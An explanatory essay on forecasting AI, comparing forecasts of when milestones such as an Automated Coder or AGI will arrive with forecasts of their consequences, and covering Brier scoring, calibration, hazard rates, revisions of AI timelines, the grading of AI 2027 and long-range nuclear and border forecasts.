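# Forecasting What AI Would Cause and Forecasting When It Will Arrive

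## Two questions about a coming development

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) mostly ask when some development will happen or what will follow once it does. A timing forecast is an estimate of when, ideally with probabilities spread over a range of dates. A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if a stated development, called the trigger, occurs, with no claim about whether it will. Much of the public argument about AI concerns dates, but some writers think the consequences are easier to foresee, because a date can depend on accidents of money, politics and discovery, while the consequences depend more on how the technology works.

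Forecasters have asked both questions about, for example, software that can replace a company's human programmers. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, calls such software an Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point where a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

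One question is when the development will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date by which they thought an Automated Coder had a 50% chance of existing. Daniel Kokotajlo gave November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Eli Lifland January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% sure it would exist were much further apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. All three used the same definition and mathematical model, but each chose their own settings for the model and adjusted its results by judgment. They also all assumed the fastest technically feasible pace, so differing views about regulation do not explain the gaps.

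Forecasters in this circle have been more definite about what comes next. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, background research for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a stricter milestone, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters expected this AI to speed up AI progress substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered an AI that can replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers. They thought that if a company trained one soon, China could probably steal the method used to train it, and possibly the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) as well.

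AI's effect on jobs is less clear, and knowing when the technology arrived has not settled it. Capable chatbots reached the public in late 2022, but more than three years later, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) still reported mixed findings. Humlum and Vestergaard found declines among early-career workers in Danish data, but no strong link between those declines and whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Davis found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages in those sectors had not fallen.

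Forecasters can also be confident about what AI would cause but unsure when it will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI smarter than people would be lethal to humanity. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they present the danger as known but decline to give a date. They write that it might take another ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They compare this to the position of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. Many people reject the consequence that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and their confidence alone doesn't show that they are right. Judging accuracy requires recording forecasts and comparing them with what happens.

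### Keeping score

Someone who says "AI will soon replace programmers" can hold that opinion almost no matter what happens. To turn it into a forecast, they have to add a probability and an outcome that other people can check.

Defining a checkable outcome can take work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries, in part, to specify what would make that prediction wrong. On Redwood's reading, the predicted systems could, among other things, automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AIs obviously cannot do any of the things on Redwood's list by the start of July 2027, the prediction is clearly false, though people could still disagree about what is obvious. The probability assigned to an outcome matters as much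 as its definition. Two people might both announce that something is coming when one thinks it 30% likely and the other 95%, and a miss should count much more against the second.

The usual measure of that embarrassment is the Brier score. Take the stated probability *p*, write the outcome *x* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap, and average over all *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *x*)²

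A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and for superforecasters, who have a proven record of high accuracy in such contests. One question was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Treated as single forecasts, those score (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

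One question proves little, though. If the machines had fallen short, the superforecasters would have come out ahead, scoring 0.0005 to the experts' 0.007. Only an average over many questions is strong evidence. For scale, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives superforecasters a score of roughly 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, which is about what a person would get by always giving the right answer 80%.

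The squaring has a purpose. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system, announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance of rain is *q* but announces *p*. The score they should expect is

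*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by announcing what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they announce 30%, and 0.30 if they announce 0%.

Brier worked through ten actual rain forecasts. His original formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores are twice the modern ones. On the modern scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.095. Judging that score requires a baseline, which is a forecast that anyone could make without insight. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. Skill is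 the improvement over the baseline, in this case an error about 55% smaller (1 − 0.095/0.21).

Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this on a longer series of 85 forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, and only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. Rain was more common when they gave it a higher probability, but they were far too confident when they expected it. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without having any skill, for example by saying 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

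By the time the Forecasting Research Institute wrote about the tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On those, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. For the Automated Coder, using a no-change rule means forecasting each year that it won't arrive that year, which would be correct until the year it arrives.

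### Milestones without sharp edges

All of this assumes that people can agree on whether the event happened. They often cannot for the best-known AI milestones, because the definitions are too loose to date the event precisely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution.

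In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the problem well by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers on the ground discuss what it will be like to be inside the cloud and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze. Visibility falls gradually and later improves, so they can't identify the step at which they enter or leave the cloud, though they all eventually agree that they are above it. The idea of the cloud was still useful because it led them to rope themselves together and pack cameras, but it was most useful from the ground and least useful in the haze.

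By September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, and they disagreed at least as much about what the term meant as about the machines themselves. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) talked to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that AGI came with the first large language models, and to the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. The median forecast of about 1,800 people on the prediction site Metaculus was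 that the first general AI system would arrive in September 2032, according to a copy of the page that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

Dates from timing forecasts aren't comparable when the forecasts describe the development differently. Ord compares two examples. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some may come from the difference between the two descriptions.

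Vague terms cause a different problem in conditional forecasts, because they make it unclear whether the condition has been met. One example is "if AGI arrives, unemployment will rise sharply". On Huang's view, AGI has already arrived and the forecast can start being checked against unemployment figures, while on Bach's view it has not. A less demanding definition of AGI makes the arrival date earlier and the likely effects milder. A careless reader can therefore create a forecast nobody made by combining the early date from one definition with the severe effects from another.

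Some definitions also include the effects that forecasters are trying to predict. Ord wants a threshold that matters for planning, so he ties transformative AI to dramatic change, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. This is sensible for his purpose, but it makes "if transformative AI arrives, technology will advance faster" close to true by definition, so forecasters deserve no credit for predicting it.

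The definition of the Automated Coder avoids that problem because it refers to what a company would prefer, not to any effect on research or employment. It is still imprecise, because companies may never face the choice and outsiders would have to guess their preference. "Replace" is also ambiguous. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience recalls last writing a line of code by hand in late 2025. The programmer has since created and shipped plenty of software with AI writing all the code, so AI has replaced the typing but not the programmer.

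Forecasters have tried different ways to settle whether AGI has arrived. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten varied tasks and agreed to treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That question will have an answer, but the answer will depend partly on Bostrom's judgment.

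### What "more tractable" could mean

The intuition that consequences are often more tractable than dates is an old one. Its defenders include Yudkowsky and Soares, who count the arrival date of dangerous AI among the "hard calls" and do not try to predict it. But a "tractable" forecast can mean one that is easy to state, likely to be right, or possible to check, and a forecast can have any one of these qualities without the others.

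In 1939 Szilard could describe the consequence but had no date to give, so the consequence was easier for him to state. In other cases the date can be easier to state, because dates have a standard format. Someone who forecasts the effect of automated coders on jobs has to choose which jobs, in which country, over what period, and compared with what.

A forecast is more likely to be right if it is vague. "AI research will go faster once software does the programming" is a safer prediction than "twice as fast within a year". Forecasts of dates can also be made safer by widening the range, for example to "between 2027 and 2070". A fair comparison therefore needs forecasts of similar precision, each measured against its own baseline. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario after its first year, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, most of its qualitative predictions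 were on pace, while the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed (later data suggested 75%). That could mean that they predicted what would happen better than how fast, or only that loose descriptions are easier to satisfy than numbers. There is also a small piece of evidence against the claim that AI's effects are easier to forecast than its timing. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the condition.

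Forecasts of when AI will arrive are easier to check than forecasts of what it will cause. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and each month after that without one is slight evidence against the earliest dates. A forecast of how automated coders will affect employment can't be checked until one exists and somebody has worked out how many programmers would have had jobs without it.

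## What a timing forecast says, and how AI dates have moved

A complete timing forecast gives a probability for every possible date, plus a probability that the development never comes. People who quote a single year usually leave out the chance that it never comes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about AGI. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

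So 2050 is not the even-odds date. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

### What "2030" leaves out

The mode of a distribution is its peak, the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. An 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%. The mode and median coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but forecasts about AI are skewed to the right, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates, so the median is later than the mode.

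In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI and uses as its meaning of AGI. According to Toby Ord in the Forethought essay, the forecast peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", and that a policymaker who understood the whole curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but thinks it is a much better summary than a single number.

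One reason for the lean is that AI cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. Another is that if progress is slower than expected, the date moves further than if progress is faster by the same factor, as a simple model from Lifland and colleagues shows. In the model, coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate until it is large enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central guesses in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Halving the doubling time brings the date forward by 11 months, while doubling it delays the date by 21 months, to early 2030.

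The forecasts that Epoch AI collected around 2023 have the same shape. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the chance was 10% by 2029, 50% by 2059 and 90% by 2148.

Mixing up the mode and the median has misled newspaper readers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in the year they thought most likely (the mode), but according to a later note on its website, their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. When the group released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group's reply, objects that the newspapers had compared the old mode with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of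 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the change look bigger.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that something arrives in a given period if it has not arrived before the period starts:

hazard rate = P(arrival in the period) / P(no arrival before the period)

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. If the current term passes without an arrival, 72% of the probability remains, so the chance of arrival in the next term (the hazard rate) is 35/72, or 49%. If that term passes too, 37% remains, and the hazard rate for the following term is 13/37, or 35%. The yearly rates are roughly 10% until 2029, 15% until 2033 and 10% until 2037. A rate that rises and then falls makes sense if today's methods will either work fairly soon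 or turn out to be missing something.

The median also moves. Suppose January 2029 comes with no such AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. Half of the remaining 72% is 36%, and his forecast puts almost that much between January 2029 and January 2033, so the new median is about January 2033. If nothing has arrived by then either, the median moves past January 2037. Forecasters with a long right tail should therefore push their dates back when nothing happens, and critics are wrong to treat every delay as an admission of error.

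A forecaster can consistently say, year after year, that an event is the same distance away. If the event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always about six and a half years, however long people have already waited. But this doesn't justify repeating a short forecast for many years. A sceptical commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that Elon Musk said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If each announcement meant a 50% chance of arrival within a year, the chance of ten misses in a row was about one in a thousand.

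### The record of revisions

The longest public record comes from Metaculus. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked its users when a single system would first be able to pass four tests. A copy of the criteria on the Longterm Wiki lists a hard Turing test, high scores on academic exams and on coding problems, and the ability to assemble a model car. Because assembling a model car is physical work, the dates are not directly comparable with forecasts about desk work.

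The Metaculus median was 2055 in January 2022, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). By February 2025 it had fallen to 4 April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. It rose to October 2033 by October 2025, but was falling again by March 2026. In early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in February 2025. In mid-2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for an easier version of the question, about 25 years earlier than the estimate from early 2020. By October 2025 that median had moved back to August 2027, and January 2026 has since passed.

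AI researchers' dates have also moved unevenly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. Katja Grace and colleagues then began a series of larger surveys, which defined high-level machine intelligence as the point where unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey and, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved only one year earlier during six years of progress that included the first large language models, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 figure, which seems to be the latest the series has published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says a fourth survey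 took place in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as coming soon.

Individual forecasters have moved their dates further. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed the median dates that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave for AGI. Some of the early dates are guesses based on other statements, and Kokotajlo's November 2020 date is for a "point of no return".

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
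|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

For the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 after the December 2025 model, mid-2028 in April 2026 and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The April change depended largely on this measure. The AI Futures Project had assumed that the length doubles every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut that to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task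 length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

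### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made predictions month by month, so its path can be compared with reality as well as its end date. The result is expressed as a percentage of the predicted pace. If the scenario places a step 20 months after its publication in April 2025, that step takes 27 months at 75% of the predicted pace and 33 months at 60%. Kokotajlo used this method to get mid-2027 or early 2028 for the Automated Coder.

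In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo first reported that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, but this was an average of very different results. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's task length measure was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by the scenario's model, or 66% of the pace shown in a graph that had been published with the wrong path by mistake. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised the overall figure from about 65% to 75%.

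By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, but the increase may not be entirely due to AI progress, because Lifland and colleagues had also changed what they were averaging. They dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of how much the public thinks about AI, since their forecast for that measure had the largest error. These choices may be reasonable, but people grading their own forecasts have an interest in making them.

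The blog Second Thoughts criticised the first grading more sharply, noting that by the authors' own estimate, AI had sped up software research by only 17% of what they predicted. The overall 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a test score, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

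The descriptive predictions for 2025 were more accurate. AI agents appeared that could book trips and order food but struggled to attract many users, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. The authors also thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The scenario has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects and making it a priority to acquire computing power in mid-2026, but as far as the authors can tell neither has happened. They came closer on the gap between Chinese and American models, which they had estimated at about six months and later measured at about four.

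The record gives some support to the idea that the order of events is easier to forecast than their dates. Coding did become the first big use of AI agents, and the predicted numbers were mostly reached late rather than not at all. But part of the order was certain in advance, because an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything can't arrive before one that beats them at coding. A good test needs steps that could have come in either order, such as the Chinese government's response.

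MIT Technology Review checked the scenario and, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), found it largely correct on revenue, power use, data centre spending, and hacking and coding abilities, but badly wrong on social, economic and regulatory change. The consultant Johannes Haus, who tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, had put its pace at about 70%. If the magazine is right, the scenario's predictions of how fast the machines would improve were more accurate than its predictions of how society would respond, which counts against the idea that consequences are easier to forecast.

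### The spread in late 2026

Two prominent forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. Ord's essay gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median as 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for remote work had been 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave 2040 for full automation.

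| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car | median April 2030 |
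| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | median 2038, 80% interval from about 2029 to 2126 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work | median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

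Comparing medians makes some of these people look further apart than they are. In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert. The AI Futures Project's range for reaching a similar level of ability a year earlier starts at 35%. They do disagree, but both think such AI could plausibly arrive within a few years. That possibility is likely to matter more to a government than whether the median is 2028 or 2040.

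Ord argues that lasting disagreement between well-informed people is a reason for each of them to hold a broad forecast, because a narrow one implies that everyone else is very unlikely to be right. Some of these people may have better models than others, but that isn't yet clear from their near-term forecasts. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

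### Whether revision counts against a forecast

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something relevant, so past revisions alone are not a reason to ignore the next forecast. Revisions suggest a mistake when the forecaster could have predicted their direction. If Lifland had expected in 2021 to be saying 2050 a year later, the 2021 forecast should already have been close to 2050.

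By that test, the record up to early 2025 looks poor. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, and the Metaculus median moved 25 years earlier in about three years, even though the passage of time alone should have pushed both dates later. One big surprise arriving in stages could produce such a run, but so could people repeatedly underreacting to the evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same tendency. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Since 2025, the AI Futures Project's dates have at least moved in both directions.

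A single wrong input can explain a large revision. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computation advanced AI needs by comparing it with living things, gave a median arrival date of 2052. A comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold one.

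Readers can also check whether a revision is unusually large. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave between a 10% and a 27% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, and by November the group's estimates centred on about 50%. A coherent forecaster who starts at 20% can reach 50% in at most 40% of cases, because half of the forecasts that reach 50% must come true and only 20% of all the forecasts do. So a jump of this size is not unusual, especially since the group's forecasts had in the meantime begun to assume no deliberate slowdown.

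The failure of the group's model is more worrying. In August, even the fastest of the authors' settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the figure they now infer from METR's report. Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident that month because extrapolations from coding uplift, company revenue and METR's task length measure all gave nearly the same date. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The authors treated the surprise as a fault in the model and looked for its cause. Their new dates still depend heavily on one estimate, though, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

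The clearest sign that timing forecasts are unreliable is a gap between answers within a single survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when AI would automate every job. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and both groups had seen the same news. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the paper as saying that the dates had moved 13 to 48 years earlier since 2022, depending on the wording. The 69-year gap between the two medians is larger than either of those shifts.

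## How far ahead dates can be forecast

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, and far enough ahead they are no better than a simple rule. The lead time at which that happens is the forecast horizon. (METR's task length measure is also called a "time horizon", but it is a different thing.) In terms of Brier scores, skill at a lead time of *t* years is

skill(*t*) = 1 − (forecasters' score at *t*) / (baseline's score at *t*)

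and the horizon is the lead time at which skill reaches zero and does not recover.

The forecasting horizon therefore depends on the kind of question, the forecasters and the baseline. Weather can be forecast only weeks ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements soon grow large enough to make the forecast useless, while eclipses can be forecast centuries ahead. Horizons for human affairs fall somewhere in between and vary widely. The baseline's score also usually gets worse with distance, so forecasters' errors can grow even as their skill relative to the baseline improves.

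### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contains little evidence on whether anyone can forecast world affairs more than about five years ahead, though people often cite it as proof that nobody can. Most of its forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. Experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. But when the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, as Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Tetlock may have encouraged the misreading by writing that there was no evidence of anyone predicting more than "the excruciatingly obvious" ten years out, when there was hardly any evidence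 either way.

The 25-year forecasts have since come due, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. These are coarse timing forecasts, since each set of answers gives three points on a curve of probability against date.

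Fifteen of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts because they had worked or published on the subject, and nine counted as border experts. The baseline forecast was always the actual frequency of such events, which over 25 years was 12% for the nuclear questions and 23% for the border questions. This baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Question and lead time | Baseline's Brier score | Non-experts | Experts |
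|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, but their skill rose from roughly zero to about 50%. So little happened in the first five years that the baseline was almost impossible to beat. The border forecasters' skill was about a third at 5 and 10 years but only about 12% at 25. Both groups still beat the baseline at 25 years, so neither had reached its horizon, though the border forecasters look much closer to theirs.

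Expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. Experts gave candidates that became nuclear powers within 25 years an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. They gave candidates that did not an average of 9%, compared with the non-experts' 13%, so they were not simply predicting more proliferation everywhere. Border experts gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%.

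Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the underlying science. Engineers know what it takes to build a nuclear bomb, while political scientists have no comparable account of what it takes to change a border. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year and North Korea in 2006. The researchers picked this answer as an example afterwards, so it is weak evidence of skill.

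The study is also small, and its questions were easy in some respects. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right. Only three countries account for all the nuclear successes. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round small risks to 0% or 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The period was also fairly calm. When the researchers rescored the separate forecasts of nuclear war as if such a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the nuclear experts did worse than the others, scoring 0.85 against 0.73, because they had thought it less likely.

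The paper extends its curves beyond 25 years and finds that forecasts about borders would become as bad as a coin flip just after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts would still be better than a coin flip after a century. These figures are too long to use as forecasting horizons, because the events are so rare that a forecaster can easily beat a coin flip by quoting a base rate.

People have to engineer AI, as they did nuclear weapons, and their work leaves evidence of their progress. But by 1997 five countries had openly built nuclear weapons, and everyone in the field knew what materials were needed. Researchers still disagree about what AGI would require, and there is no record of how often countries or companies succeed in building it.

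### Why old forecasts are little help

Muehlhauser, working for Open Philanthropy, tried to get more evidence by scoring other long-range forecasts from the past, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

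Even forecasts that can be scored often lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a high success rate reflects insight or easy questions. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. When one method did seem to beat another, it was hard to know why without a controlled experiment.

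Muehlhauser also paid for a new study of long-range forecasts, which ran into some of the same problems. So the shortage of proven long-range successes is weak evidence that long-range forecasting is impossible. Lists of famous predictions don't help, because a writer can pick hits or blunders to suit either conclusion.

### The record on AI

Scored forecasts about AI cover periods of about six months to three years, and their quality depends at least as much on the question as on the length of the period.

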